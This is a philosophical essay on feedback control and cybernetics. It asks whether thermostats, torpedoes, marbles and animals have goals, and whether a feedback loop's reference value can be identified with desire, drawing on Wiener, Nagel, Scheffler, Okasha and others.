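# Desire and purpose as products of feedback, and what this implies about the good

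## What is a feedback system, and why did cyberneticians say that it has a purpose?

Cybernetics is the study of control and communication in animals and machines. The field took its name from *Cybernetics* (1948), a book by the American mathematician Norbert Wiener, and the word comes from the Greek for steering a ship. A helmsman compares the ship's heading with its intended course and moves the rudder to reduce the difference. Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943) had already argued in *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* that a machine that does the same thing behaves purposefully, and that one analysis of purpose covers machines, animals and people.

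The argument interested philosophers and psychologists as well as engineers, because people explain their actions by what they want, and it offered an account of pursuing a goal in terms of ordinary physical causes. If wanting is a feedback process, we might be able to learn what is good for a creature by finding out what its feedback loops maintain, though that conclusion requires several further steps.

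Engineers built feedback devices long before they had a theory of them. In "The Engineering of Purpose," a chapter of *The Things We Do*, Gary Cziko traces them to a water clock that Ktesibios, a barber and mechanic in Alexandria, built in the third century BC. Water runs out of a full vessel faster than out of a half-empty one, so Ktesibios kept the water level steady with a float, much like the one in a toilet tank. James Watt's governor of 1788 made feedback famous. Two metal balls spin on a shaft that the steam engine drives. When the engine speeds up, the balls fly outward and partly close the steam valve, and when it slows, they sink and open the valve again.

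### The loop and its arithmetic

An electric room heater can illustrate the parts of a feedback system. Its power rises smoothly the further the room falls below the temperature on the dial. A sensor measures the air temperature, which is the controlled variable. The dial holds the reference value (also called the set point), say 20 °C. The controller subtracts the sensed temperature from the reference value to get the error, and the heater turns the error into action by warming the air. Cold weather and open windows are disturbances, since they would change the temperature if the heater did not respond. The warmed air reaches the sensor, so the action changes the measurement that produced it, which closes the loop. The feedback is negative because the action opposes the error. If the wiring were reversed, the heater's power would rise as the room got warmer, and the feedback would be positive,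 as it is when a microphone howls because it is too close to its own loudspeaker.

Franklin, Powell and Emami-Naeini divide a household furnace into the same parts in *An Overview and Brief History of Feedback Control* (Pearson). Their thermostat is cruder than the heater above, whose smooth response makes the algebra easier. The thermostat switches the furnace fully on a little below the reference temperature and fully off a little above it, so the temperature rises and falls around that value.

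Let p be the sensed temperature and r the reference value. Let o be the action, counted as the number of degrees the heater adds to the room, and let d be the disturbance, counted as the temperature at which the room would settle with the heater off. The gain G is the amount of action per degree of error. Two equations describe the arrangement:

o = G(r − p)

p = o + d

The first equation describes the controller and the second describes the room, and both hold at the same time. Substituting one into the other gives p = (Gr + d)/(1 + G), so the error, r − p, is (r − d)/(1 + G). The table shows the results for a gain of 100 and a reference value of 20, alongside those for a heater with no sensor that always adds 15 degrees.

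| Disturbance d | Action o, with feedback | Temperature p, with feedback | Temperature with a fixed 15 degrees of heat |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 19.80 | 19.80 | 15 |
| 5 | 14.85 | 19.85 | 20 |
| 10 | 9.90 | 19.90 | 25 |
| 15 | 4.95 | 19.95 | 30 |

The fixed heater gets the temperature exactly right on the one day it was tuned for and badly wrong on the others. With feedback, when the disturbance rises by five degrees, the action falls by 4.95 degrees and the room warms by only a twentieth of a degree. The action nearly cancels the disturbance, so the controlled variable, the room's temperature, hardly changes. Someone who looked only at the thermometer would see little sign of either change.

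William Powers, who applied control theory to psychology, derived the same result in *Quantitative Analysis of Purposive Systems* (1978) for any organism whose actions affect what it senses, provided that the loop settles down. The equations need not be linear. The result depends on the loop gain, which is the product of all the effects on one trip around the loop. If the gain is negative and large, the action changes by enough to cancel almost all of the disturbance, and the sensed quantity stays nearly constant. Powers tested people who used a stick to hold a bar of light steady on a screen while a computer disturbed its position. He estimated the size of their loop gain at around 30 or more, which leaves at most about 3 percent of the disturbance uncancelled.

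The gain determines how close the heater above keeps the room to 20 °C. When d is 5, the room settles at 12.5 °C with a gain of 1 and at 18.6 °C with a gain of 10. In a Stanford lecture, *Feedback control systems*, Stephen Boyd gives the general rule that feedback in simple loops of this kind divides the error by one plus the loop gain. He uses the example of a heater meant to keep a metal plate at 150 °F. If the surrounding air is five degrees colder than the designer assumed, the plate ends up five degrees too cold without feedback, but less than half a degree too cold with a loop gain of 10. Some error always remains in a loop like this, because the error drives the heater. When d is 5, a room at exactly 20 °C would get no heat and would start to cool.

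Raising the gain without limit can make a real loop unstable, because effects take time. The two equations leave this out by treating everything in the loop as simultaneous. Suppose the heater can also cool, and one calculates its action in turns, reading the thermometer, setting the heater, then reading again. The room starts at 5 °C, so the error is 15, and with a gain of 100 the heater adds 1,500 degrees. The next correction is enormous in the other direction. Powers showed that the calculation can be made stable by moving the action only a fraction of the way towards its computed value at each turn. Here a fraction of 1/101 gives the right action, 14.85 degrees, in one move. Fractions between 1/101 and 2/101 overshoot and then settle. Above 2/101, each overshoot is bigger than the last: at 3/101 the action goes from 0 to about 45, then to −45, then to 134. A loop with a working sensor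 and a sensible reference value can therefore still fail if it corrects too strongly for the speed at which it responds.

A loop can also fail when its sensor doesn't track the quantity it is meant to control. If the sensor in the heated room reads two degrees low, the loop will bring the reading to about 19.8 and the room to about 21.8. In the Pearson textbook, one author reports that he had new ovens installed on the other side of the wall from his thermostat, and his study now gets very cold whenever the oven is on. The same book repeats a story about a new worker at a nitroglycerin factory, under orders to keep a reading below 300 degrees, whose supervisor found him holding the thermometer under the cold tap. Powers summarized the point by saying that control systems "control input, not output". The loop keeps the sensed quantity near the reference value, but whether the temperature of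 the house stays there too depends on whether the sensor tracks it.

Powers also pointed out that the word "input" had misled a generation of readers of Wiener's diagrams. Engineers draw the reference signal as an arrow entering the machine from outside, because a user sets it. In an animal, only processes inside the organism can set it. Powers said that "purpose" is another name for this signal.

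### Purpose in the paper of 1943

The 1943 paper came out of war work by Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow, who were trying to build a device to predict where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell reached it. The predictor was not a success, as Andrew Pickering notes in *The Birth of Cybernetics*, but to work on it Wiener needed to describe both the pilot who dodged and the gunner who aimed in mathematics that would also fit the machinery. Their co-author, Arturo Rosenblueth, was a Mexican physiologist then at Harvard.

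The three men begin by ignoring what a thing is made of and looking only at what it does to its surroundings and what its surroundings do to it. They count any change of a thing in relation to its surroundings as behaviour. That covers nearly everything, so they divide behaviour into active and passive. Behaviour is active when the object itself supplies the energy for what it does, and passive when the energy comes from elsewhere. A thrown stone is passive, and so is a soaring bird, because it only controls energy that stays in the air around it.

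Rosenblueth and his colleagues divide active behaviour into purposeful and purposeless, or random. Behaviour is purposeful if it "may be interpreted as directed to the attainment of a goal", where a goal is a final condition in which the object reaches a definite relation, in space or time, to some other object or event. They concede that "may be interpreted" is vague, perhaps so vague as to make the distinction useless, but they defend the distinction by pointing to voluntary action, in which a person selects a purpose and the movements follow. They call this a physiological fact, with nothing arbitrary about it. Someone who decides to drink a glass of water, for example, does not command particular muscles to contract by particular amounts.

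Rosenblueth and colleagues then deny that every machine is purposeful. A roulette wheel is designed to have no purpose. A clock serves its owner's purposes, but its movement doesn't tend towards any final condition. A gun may also serve a purpose, but someone can fire it at random, so reaching a target isn't part of how it works. But they call a torpedo with a target-seeking mechanism intrinsically purposeful. These examples separate the use someone makes of a machine from what the machine itself tends towards. They don't show that the torpedo has a purpose in the sense in which a thirsty person has one, and Rosenblueth and colleagues move from tending towards a target to having a purpose with little argument. Even after the examples, they grant that the definition is "relatively vague, and hence operationally largely meaningless", but they keep the concept because they find it useful.

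"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" divides purposeful behaviour by whether signals from the goal correct the movement while it is under way. A torpedo that seeks its target corrects its course all the way in. A snake's strike at a frog is over so quickly that nerve impulses could hardly travel from eye to brain to muscle in time to alter it. The paper calls behaviour under continuing correction "teleological", an old philosophical term for explanation by ends. It also states that all purposeful behaviour may be considered to require negative feedback, which seems to exclude the snake's strike. The likeliest reading is that the snake needs a signal from the frog at some time before it strikes, and lacks one only during the strike.

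Feedback behaviour divides further into predictive and non-predictive. An amoeba follows the source to which it reacts, whereas a cat chasing a mouse runs towards where the mouse is going to be. The cat's chase takes first-order prediction, because the cat has to foresee only one path. Hitting a moving target with a stone takes second-order prediction, because the thrower must also foresee the path of the stone. Using a bow or a sling takes a higher order still. The authors guess that people may differ from other mammals partly in how many orders they can manage. They acknowledge that each division in their scheme picks out one feature they found interesting, and that other classifications would serve other ends.

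Some of the evidence came from neurology. As Wiener later told it, he and Bigelow reasoned that if voluntary movement depends on feedback, it should be able to fail the way an overcorrecting machine does. They asked Rosenblueth whether any illness made patients overshoot when reaching for something and then swing back and forth out of control. Rosenblueth immediately named purpose tremor, which often goes with injury to the cerebellum. A patient with this tremor looks well at rest. But when the patient tries to lift a glass of water, each correction is out of proportion to the error, so the hand swings past the glass, swings back too far, and empties it before it gets near the mouth. Wiener compared this patient with one who has tabes dorsalis, a late effect of syphilis that destroys the nerves that sense the position of the legs. That patient has strong muscles but has lost a sensor, and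 so watches the ground while walking and totters if blindfolded.

This is decent evidence that reaching for a glass works by feedback, since Wiener and Bigelow predicted the symptom from the theory without knowing that doctors had already described it. Other tremors have other causes, as Wiener knew. The tremor of Parkinson's disease is typically worst at rest and often eases when the patient starts a task. The patient with purpose tremor clearly wants the water, and the fault lies in carrying out that purpose, so we can learn little from the case about what it is to have a purpose.

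### Goals without causes in the future

Purpose had a bad reputation in science in 1943 because it seemed to require future events to cause present ones. Francis Heylighen and Cliff Joslyn explain in *Goal-directedness*, on the Principia Cybernetica Web, that mechanical causes lie in the past, while a goal lies in the future and yet appears to determine what happens now.

Feedback removes the puzzle by replacing the future event with a present cause. The torpedo's rudder turns in response to the current angle between the torpedo's heading and the direction of the signal from the ship. The rudder changes the heading, the new heading changes the angle, and the new angle moves the rudder again. Each turn has the same explanation whether the torpedo hits the ship or the ship escapes, which would be hard to understand if the future strike caused the turns. Cziko describes this as present causes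 with present effects, acting in a circle.

The paper itself is more cautious than that. Rosenblueth and colleagues say that causality is beyond its scope and that purposefulness, as they define it, doesn't depend on causality. They argue that earlier thinkers defined teleology to include a cause that comes after its effect, and that critics who rightly rejected this backward causation also rejected purpose. In the paper's restricted sense, a teleological system is one controlled by error, and it can be fully deterministic.

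The restriction makes the definition more precise, though less than it first seems. They define the error as the difference between the object's present state and the final state "interpreted as the purpose", so somebody still has to interpret a state as the purpose. That is easy for a heater with a dial. For a marble rolling to the bottom of a bowl, it is not obvious what would stop an observer from calling the bottom its goal, and later critics of the definition emphasized such cases.

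### Goal, desire and good

Even if the definition is right and the heater has the goal of a 20 °C reading, it does not follow that the heater desires anything. Human bodies hold their temperature within a few degrees by sweating and shivering, mostly without the person wanting anything in particular, and a person can want rain tomorrow while having no means of changing the weather. These seem to be cases of feedback without desire and of desire without feedback, and anyone who equates the two has to explain them.

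A feedback system can reach its goal without the result being good. If someone sets the thermostat to 45 °C, the loop still keeps the error small and corrects for draughts just as well, but the people in the room become ill. The equations include the target temperature r but don't determine what it should be.

The word "good" is ambiguous. Mark Schroeder, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Value Theory* (2008), distinguishes several kinds of sentence that use it, including "that is a good knife" and "it is good for him to talk to her". A good knife is good of its kind, meaning that it does well what knives are for. The Finnish philosopher Georg Henrik von Wright, in lectures including *Utilitarian and Medical Goodness* (Gifford Archives), noted that a poor knife can be useful when one needs it without being any better as a knife. Something that is good for someone benefits that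 particular being. Von Wright thought that a car has a good of its own only in a manner of speaking, and he took "oil is good for the car" to mean that oil keeps the car fit for its owner's purposes.

Moral goodness is a third sense of "good". Roger Crisp's *Well-Being*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the example of a donation to a development charity. The gift may be morally good and good for the people it helps, but whether giving it was good for the donor is still an open question. The three senses also differ in the case of a target-seeking torpedo. A torpedo that never misses is a good torpedo, but its success is very bad for the ship's crew and doesn't benefit the torpedo, which the explosion destroys. Whether anyone should have fired it depends on the war.

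## Does every system that returns to a fixed state have a goal?

Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow defined a goal as a final condition in which an object reaches a definite relation to something else. They wanted this definition to cover torpedoes but not clocks or guns. In *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness* (1950), the American philosopher Richard Taylor argued that their terms were too loose to exclude clocks and guns. They had counted any change of an object in relation to its surroundings as behaviour, so a boulder behaves whenever a sheep walks past it. They called the relation in their definition of a goal a "correlation", but used the word only once and never defined it. Taylor took it in its ordinary sense, in which two things are correlated if they stand in some relation to each other.

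Every active object ends up in a relation of that kind. A clock runs down with its hands at a definite angle, and a bullet fired at random comes to rest at a definite distance from the nearest tree. If a goal is just whatever final condition comes about, then the clock's goal was to stop with its hands at that angle.

Rosenblueth and Wiener replied to Taylor in the same October 1950 issue of *Philosophy of Science*, in a paper titled *Purposeful and Non-Purposeful Behavior*. They remarked that he seemed to object to nearly everything in their earlier paper. Their best-known example, which Cziko quotes in *The Things We Do*, is a car that follows a man along a road to run him down. They asked what important difference it would make to an analysis of the car's behaviour if mechanical sense organs and controls replaced the driver.

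The example answers part of Taylor's objection. If the man had run to the left, the car would have turned left after him, whereas the bullet would have gone to the same spot wherever the tree had stood. How the car would have behaved in other circumstances matters, and a definition that mentions only the final condition leaves this out. But the example doesn't show that a machine can have a purpose, because Rosenblueth and Wiener describe the car from the start as having one.

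In their 1950 reply, Rosenblueth and Wiener also conceded that passive objects such as a compass needle and a weighted roulette wheel can behave purposefully (Nahas, 2025, *Organisms as Agents*). In 1943 they had used a roulette wheel as their example of a machine without a purpose. They held that purpose must be "recognizable from the nature of the act", without any study of what is inside the object, and a weighted wheel keeps stopping in the same place.

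The philosopher Hans Jonas used a similar substitution to argue for the opposite conclusion. As Nahas explains the argument, when a pilot steers a ship, the purpose belongs to the pilot, and nobody supposes that the two have merged into one purposive whole. If a steering mechanism takes over, it makes the same rudder corrections, but Jonas denied that it acquires the pilot's purpose, since the corrections are only a means of getting where the pilot wanted to go. A pilot under orders may even steer for a purpose that is entirely the commander's. Likewise, a driver forced at gunpoint to chase the man turns the car's wheel just as a willing driver does. The car's movements are good evidence that it is tracking the man, but they don't show who wants him dead, or whether anyone does.

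### Seeking what is not there

According to the 1943 paper, an object pursuing a goal needs signals from the goal at some time. Israel Scheffler objected in 1959, and again in 1963, that animals and people often seek things that can't send any signals. Tugby (2024), in *The property of goal-directedness*, retells Scheffler's example of a cat crouching in front of a mousehole from which nothing emerges. If the hole is empty, there is no mouse to guide the cat.

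The room heater doesn't have this problem because its dial supplies the reference value. It needs no signal from anything at 20 °C, and works even if no part of the house is at that temperature. In 1979, the philosopher Fred Adams proposed a similar solution for feedback systems in general. According to Tugby's *Teleology*, Adams held that a feedback system works from an internal representation of its target, like the dial of a thermostat. The cat would then need an internal state that a mouse would match.

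This repair deals with the case of the empty hole, but it gives up the rule that purpose must be recognizable from the act alone. It also raises the question of what makes a dial's position represent 20 °C. If the answer is that people read it that way, the representation depends on them, but the cyberneticians wanted the goal to belong to the machine. Tugby doubts that anything as simple as a thermostat represents anything to itself.

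Scheffler raised a further objection, which he called the difficulty of multiple goals. When nothing comes out of the hole, the cat's crouching is equally consistent with its being after a mouse or a bird. If behaviour is all that gives the cat a goal, there seems to be no fact about which one it is after. The natural reply is that the cat would have pounced if a mouse had appeared.

Replies of this kind work well for simple machines and badly for animals. Scheffler also imagined a dog shut in a cave and pawing at the door. If it is freezing outside, the dog may want to get out but stay where it is once the door opens and it feels the cold. Its goal was to get out, even though it is false that it would leave if the door opened. We could add "provided that its goal doesn't change", but then the definition of a goal contains the word "goal". We could add "in ideal conditions", but Tugby suspects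 that we can't tell which conditions are ideal for the dog without already knowing its goal. An electrician can work out what the heater would do at 15 °C from its wiring and the position of its dial. Nobody has a comparable diagram of the dog, and the dog, unlike the heater, can change its own goal.

### Marbles, pendulums and leaking buckets

Most later definitions use two features that the car has and the clock lacks. Tugby calls a system plastic with respect to an outcome if it reaches that outcome from different starting positions or by different causal paths, and persistent if it compensates for disturbances, within a certain range, that would otherwise prevent the outcome. A hunting falcon is both, because it flies towards its prey from wherever it starts and adjusts its flight if the prey moves.

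A marble in a bowl also seems to be both. It rolls to the bottom from any point on the side, and it comes back if someone flicks it. A pendulum disturbed by a gust of wind swings in smaller and smaller arcs until it hangs straight down again. Taylor had already brought up the pendulum in 1950. Few people would say that it seeks its lowest point.

The obvious answer is that marbles and pendulums contain no feedback. A marble, for example, has no sensor or controller. But William Wimsatt observed in *Some Problems with the Concept of ‘Feedback’* (1970) that Taylor, Scheffler and the people they criticized had all accepted the concept of feedback on more or less intuitive grounds. He wrote that it had not yet received the critical attention it deserved.

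A leaking bucket illustrates how hard it is to say what counts as feedback. Suppose that a tap adds two litres of water a minute, and that the bucket leaks 0.2 litres a minute for every litre it holds. At ten litres the leak equals the inflow and the level stays put. If someone pours in another five litres, the leak rises to three litres a minute and the level falls back. If someone scoops five litres out, the leak drops to one litre a minute and the level recovers. With h for the number of litres in the bucket, the rate of change is 2 − 0.2h, which is the same as:

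rate of change = 0.2 × (10 − h)

In this form, the equation gives the bucket a reference value of 10, an error of 10 − h and a gain of 0.2. The level and the leak affect each other in a way that opposes any departure from ten litres. Taylor suggested that an object is under negative feedback when the effects of its behaviour act back on it to oppose whatever it is doing, and the bucket arguably fits that description. But no part of the bucket compares anything with ten litres. If someone opens the tap to four litres a minute, the level settles at twenty, and the same algebra gives a reference value of 20.

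An engineer would reply that real feedback needs one part that senses the level and another that holds the reference value. That excludes the bucket. But calling a float a sensor is saying what it is for, so this account of feedback assumes that the parts have functions. On one popular theory, which Tugby defends and also attributes to Ernest Nagel, a part has a function when it contributes to a goal of the whole system. If that theory is right, defining goals in terms of feedback is circular, because feedback depends on functions and functions depend on goals.

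One answer is that a part's function is whatever natural selection or a designer chose it for. A system's goals would then depend on its history, so if a perfect copy of a heater came together by accident, it would have no goal, even though it would keep a room just as warm. Function in this sense can also differ from the goal. In *Goal Attributions in Biology*, Okasha (2022) discusses the philosopher Larry Wright's example of freshwater plankton that respond to light by moving up and down during the day, which keeps the light around them fairly constant. But Okasha thinks they probably evolved this habit because it keeps them away from predators.

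### Sommerhoff's definition

In *Analytical Biology* (1950), Gerd Sommerhoff offered a definition of goal-directed behaviour that doesn't mention feedback. He called the relation he had in mind directive correlation. Let R be a response at a certain time, E the state of the environment at the same time, and G a later result that comes about only if R and E match. Let X be some earlier state of affairs. The response is directively correlated with the environment, with respect to G, if two conditions hold:

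1. If X had been different, within some range, both R and E would have been different.
2. In each of those cases R and E would still have matched, so that G would still have followed.

The snake's strike, which was awkward for Rosenblueth and his colleagues because no signal corrects it on the way, fits this definition well. X is the frog's position when the strike begins, E is its position when the jaws arrive, R is the place where the jaws arrive, and G is the capture. If the frog had been ten centimetres further to the right, the strike would have been too. A snake that always struck straight ahead would sometimes catch a frog, but it would fail the first condition because its aim wouldn't depend on the frog. A heater controlled only by an outdoor thermometer would also fit the definition if it gave exactly the right amount of heat for each reading, because the weather would determine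 both the heater's output and the room's heat loss. So Sommerhoff's definition covers compensation in general, of which negative feedback is one kind.

### Nagel's definition and the temperature of the body

Nagel developed Sommerhoff's idea in *The Structure of Science* (1961) for systems in which several parts together maintain some state. In Tugby's account of the analysis, a system has parts A, B, C and so on, and G is a state of the whole system that depends on the states of its parts. The system starts in G, with its parts in states A₀, B₀ and C₀. Suppose A then changes to A₁, which would take the system out of G if B and C stayed the same. Nagel called such a change a primary variation. The system is "directively organized" towards G if, whenever A changes within a certain range, B and C also change, to states B₁ and C₁ that keep the system in G or return it there. Nagel allowed for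 changes in the environment by adding a variable for it.

Human body temperature is one example. Let G be a core temperature close to 37 °C. Let A be the heat the body loses directly through the skin, B the heat it loses by evaporation, mostly of sweat, and C the heat it produces. The temperature stays constant only while C equals A plus B. The figures in the table are in watts and are rounded for illustration.

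| Situation | A: loss through skin | B: loss by evaporation | C: heat produced | C − A − B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild room | 80 | 20 | 100 | 0 |
| Cold wind, B and C unchanged | 180 | 20 | 100 | −100 |
| Cold wind, with less sweat and with shivering | 180 | 10 | 190 | 0 |
| Hot day, with more sweat | 20 | 80 | 100 | 0 |

The second row describes a primary variation. A deficit of 100 watts would at first cool a 70-kilogram person by about 1.5 °C an hour, which is dangerous within a few hours. In the third row, the wind is still blowing, but the other variables have changed to make up the deficit. On the hot day, the body needs the opposite correction and makes it in a different way.

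The definition also lets us measure how goal-directed something is. If the body could produce at most 400 watts of heat, by shivering and other means, and always lost at least 10 through evaporation, it could cope with losses through the skin of up to 390 watts. A body that could cope with a wider range of losses would be more strongly directed towards 37 °C. Nagel didn't specify what mechanism causes the changes, so he didn't have to say what counts as a sensor.

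But the definition so far seems to cover the marble and the pendulum, so Nagel added that the variables must be independent of one another, or "orthogonal". The state of one part at a given moment must not, by natural law, determine the states of the others at that moment. His example was Watt's governor. When the governor is disconnected from the steam engine, its arms can turn at any speed, whatever the speed of the engine. The two speeds vary together in the working engine only because someone connected them.

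Body temperature passes this test. The laws of heat allow a body to lose 180 watts through the skin while producing only 100, and this can happen to a patient who doesn't shiver under a general anaesthetic. In a healthy person, heat loss and heat production rise together because the nervous system links them.

The pendulum fails the test if we describe it as Nagel did. His variables were the displacement of the weight and the force that pulls it back. For a given pendulum, the angle at which the weight hangs determines the force, so the variables aren't independent and the pendulum isn't goal-directed.

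But other variables give a different result. If the weight presses down with a force of one newton and a steady breeze pushes it sideways with 0.1 newtons, the pendulum comes to rest at about 6° from the vertical. If the sideways force doubles, it comes to rest at about 11°. Let A be the push of the wind, B the angle and G the state of hanging still. A change in the wind alone would end G, because the forces would no longer balance at the old angle, but the angle then changes until the pendulum hangs still again. The wind and the angle are independent, since someone can hold the weight at 30° on a calm day. All of Nagel's formal conditions therefore appear to hold.

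Nagel could answer that G has to be a state distinctive of the system, and that hanging still isn't distinctive of a pendulum. That may be right, but saying which of a system's states are distinctive comes close to saying which are its goals. Natural law also probably doesn't connect the marble's variables any more tightly than the governor's. On a level table, the marble can rest anywhere, because no force brings it back. The bowl connects the marble's position to the force on it, much as the linkage connects the engine to the governor.

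A pendulum and a good heater respond differently to a steady disturbance. If the pendulum's supposed goal is its lowest point, it returns there after a gust, but a steady breeze holds it away from that point, and a stronger breeze holds it further away. With a heater that has a gain of 100, a steady disturbance changes the temperature by only about a hundredth as much as it would without the heater. This is a difference of degree, since a heater with a gain of 1 only halves the change, but it doesn't depend on a judgement about what the parts are for.

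Since plasticity and persistence come in degrees, Tugby wonders why we shouldn't accept that the marble is goal-directed, only much less so than a homing missile. It returns to the bottom of the bowl from anywhere inside, but not from outside. This position is consistent, and Rosenblueth and Wiener had practically adopted it when they accepted the compass needle as goal-directed. But calling something goal-directed then tells us very little about wanting, because nobody thinks that a marble wants anything even slightly. Others add a further requirement. The philosopher Mark Bedau has argued that nothing counts as a goal unless reaching it is good in some way. Barandiaran and Rama, in *Sensorimotor teleology and goal-directedness*, ground goals in the way that living things maintain themselves, which neither a marble nor a torpedo does.

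### Guidance from a surrounding field

The biologist Daniel McShea and the philosopher Gunnar Babcock look for the source of goal-directedness outside the object. McShea writes on Duke University's *Teleology* page that all goal-directed systems consist of an entity that moves or changes within a larger field, which directs it. A homing torpedo follows the sound of a ship's engines through the water, and cells migrating through an embryo often follow chemical gradients much larger than themselves. The field is present wherever the entity starts, which explains plasticity, and wherever it strays, which explains persistence. Like the feedback loop, the field explains goal-directed behavior by a present cause instead of a future one.

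McShea adds that the entity needs some freedom. If someone moves a helium balloon three centimetres to the left, every atom in it moves three centimetres to the left on average, while still bouncing about at random. McShea uses the balloon to illustrate how a whole can direct its parts, but denies that a helium atom has a goal. In a goal-directed system, the entity needs enough freedom to make errors and enough direction from above to correct them.

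The theory draws attention to the surrounding field, which a diagram of a loop can hide. A torpedo with a perfect steering mechanism would go nowhere in particular in a silent sea. But the field can't be the whole explanation. A log floating beside the torpedo is surrounded by the same sound, but it drifts because it has no hydrophones or rudder. Similarly, air surrounds a thermostat, but the dial determines whether the room ends up at 20 °C or 25 °C. The theory also doesn't obviously exclude the marble, which rolls around in something larger that directs it. Babcock, for one, seems content to include the marble as a weak case.

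Scheffler's cat is a harder case for McShea and Babcock, because a mouse that doesn't exist has no field. McShea speculates that human wants are themselves fields. Someone who wants to post a letter may stop to pick up the newspaper, take a phone call and drive around a closed road, and still get to the post office. On his view, the want is a large, slowly changing brain state that surrounds the quicker processes of thought and movement and keeps bringing them back. That would explain how people can look for things that don't exist. But it puts the directing field inside the person, and so comes close to Adams's view that goals depend on something internal.

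### Discovered or projected?

Everyone in this dispute assumes that falcons and thermostats are goal-directed and that pendulums are not, or at least are less so. Okasha asks what justifies that assumption. The processes that philosophers call goal-directed include a tadpole's growth into a frog, the control of body temperature, a salmon's return to the stream where it hatched and the writing of an article. All of them reliably reach some end state despite disturbances, but explaining how a salamander regrows a leg doesn't help explain how a salmon finds its stream. "Goal-directed" isn't a technical term in most of biology, and psychologists have found that people tend, from an early age, to see purposes where there are none.

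Perhaps these processes have in common only that they look to us as if someone were aiming at the result, and so we project a goal onto them. Okasha gives an example of how this impression can mislead. *Portia* spiders take long detours when they hunt, losing sight of their prey on the way, and they appear to survey the ground and plan a route before they set off. Experiments showed that the spider follows a simple rule, turning one way or the other according to the horizontal lines in its field of view, so it would be wrong to explain the detour by a plan.

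Okasha doesn't conclude that all goals are projections. He thinks definitions based on outward behaviour have failed, because none of them excludes the marble, identifies a single goal for each process and allows for goals that are never reached, as when the salmon's stream has dried up. The difficulty with the pendulum in the wind supports his first objection. He adds that people fit such definitions rather poorly, since they often give up or change their minds when something gets in the way. We call their actions goal-directed, however erratic, because a thought of the goal produced them.

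If goals are real, Okasha expects their common feature to lie inside the system. The biologist Ernst Mayr had proposed that a process is goal-directed when an evolved programme, mainly a genetic one, controls it. Nagel objected that the knee-jerk reflex is also programmed but has no goal, and that we recognize goals without seeing a programme. Okasha rejects the second objection because how we recognize a goal-directed process is a separate question from what makes it goal-directed. His own objection to Mayr is that genes don't work like a stored list of instructions, since their effects depend heavily on the conditions around them.

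Okasha's preferred candidate is an inner state, not necessarily conscious, that represents the goal and helps to bring it about. He writes that a system can produce goal-directed behaviour by comparing such a state with its actual state and then altering the actual one. A heater does something very similar with its dial. He grants that not all goal-directed behaviour in animals works this way. The tadpole's inner state would presumably have to be in its genes, and whether genes can represent the shape of an adult frog is much more controversial than whether a brain can represent the world. If they can't, then either the tadpole isn't pursuing a goal when it turns into a frog, or all it shares with the salmon is how it appears to us.

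## Where in a feedback system is the desire?

If a goal is an inner state, as Okasha suggests, several parts of a feedback system could be that state or correspond to wanting in some other way. Suppose a woman in a shower likes the water at 39 °C. The reference value, 39 °C, is what she wants. She may feel the error as a lack. Her action, turning the tap, is the striving. The controlled variable is the temperature of the water on her skin, and when it reaches 39 °C, she has what she wanted.

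| Moment | Reference value (°C) | Sensed temperature (°C) | Error | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| She steps in | 39 | 25 | 14 | turns the tap towards hot |
| The water warms up | 39 | 39 | 0 | leaves the tap alone |
| Someone runs a hot tap downstairs | 39 | 33 | 6 | turns it further towards hot |
| The water recovers, and she decides to end with a cold rinse | 15 | 39 | −24 | turns it towards cold |

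The desire can't be the result, since the woman in the shower wants warm water while the water is still cold. It can't be the action either, because in the second row she does nothing but still wants the water to stay warm. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009), the most widely held theory is that to desire something is to be disposed to do whatever one believes is likely to bring it about. Someone can want a mango without being willing to go to the shop for it just now. The woman has such a disposition even while she stands still, since she would turn the tap if the water cooled. In a feedback system, that disposition depends on the whole loop.

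The error is a better candidate for the desire, because wanting often feels like lacking something. But the error is zero in the second row. Perhaps the error corresponds to what philosophers call an occurrent desire, one that is playing some role in a person's mind at the moment, and a reference value without an error corresponds to a standing desire, which is not. The encyclopedia's example of a standing desire doesn't fit this. Ben wants new skates for two or three months before he gets them, and most of the time he isn't thinking about them. If his desire is a reference value, the error is there the whole time, because he doesn't have the skates. The feedback account therefore needs something other than the error to switch Ben's loop on and off. An error can also exist without anyone feeling it, as it does in a room heater all winter.

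The reference value is the best candidate for what she wants. It stays at 39 °C whatever happens to the water, and it changes when she changes her mind. But a reference value does nothing by itself. A thermostat in a shop window may be set to 20 °C without being connected to any heating. So if a feedback system contains desires, they are probably reference values in loops that can act on them.

A higher gain doesn't usually mean more striving, which is a reason to doubt that the gain is the strength of the desire. It reduces the error, but the disturbance still determines how much the system has to act. In *Living Control Systems*, a collection of his papers, Powers adds that successful control doesn't feel like trying. People just look at a thing or write their names, and they notice effort mainly when control is failing.

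### Which of the two has to change?

Philosophers since Elizabeth Anscombe have distinguished beliefs from desires by their direction of fit. Beliefs are supposed to fit the world, whereas the world is supposed to fit desires. A till receipt and a shopping list may name the same items, but if the receipt doesn't match what is in the bag, the receipt is wrong, whereas a mismatch with the list means the shopper has to go back to the shop.

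Cziko describes a machine with both kinds of fit in *A Psychological Perspective on Purpose*, another chapter of *The Things We Do*. When a driver reaches 65 miles per hour and presses the cruise control button, the device stores that speed. The stored value initially matches the car's speed, as a record would, but from then on the device adjusts the car to match the stored value. When the car slows down on a hill, the comparator, which subtracts the actual speed from the stored one, produces an error that changes the flow of fuel.

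The comparator in a cruise control receives two signals, the stored speed of 65 and the car's measured speed, and these can be physically alike. In a pressure controller that Powers describes, both signals are voltages. The stored value resembles a desire and the measurement resembles a belief because of how the rest of the device uses them. If the error instead changed the stored value until it matched the car's speed, the same comparator would be part of a recording instrument.

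That captures one interpretation of direction of fit, in which the world tends to cause true beliefs, and desires tend to cause a world that satisfies them. In another interpretation, beliefs ought to conform to the world and the world ought to conform to desires. Nothing in the cruise control makes it true that the car ought to go 65. The encyclopedia reports no consensus about which interpretation is right.

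The causal interpretation also has trouble with reference values that nobody can act on. Powers thought that people compare the world with what they expect as well as with what they want. If the sun rose in the west one morning, they would experience an enormous error. But an expectation is a kind of belief. A bride may expect rain and want sunshine, and if the sun comes out, her expectation was wrong and her wish has come true. Comparing the sunshine with what she expected gives an error, and comparing it with what she wanted gives none, but the subtraction doesn't determine which value was the expectation and which was the wish.

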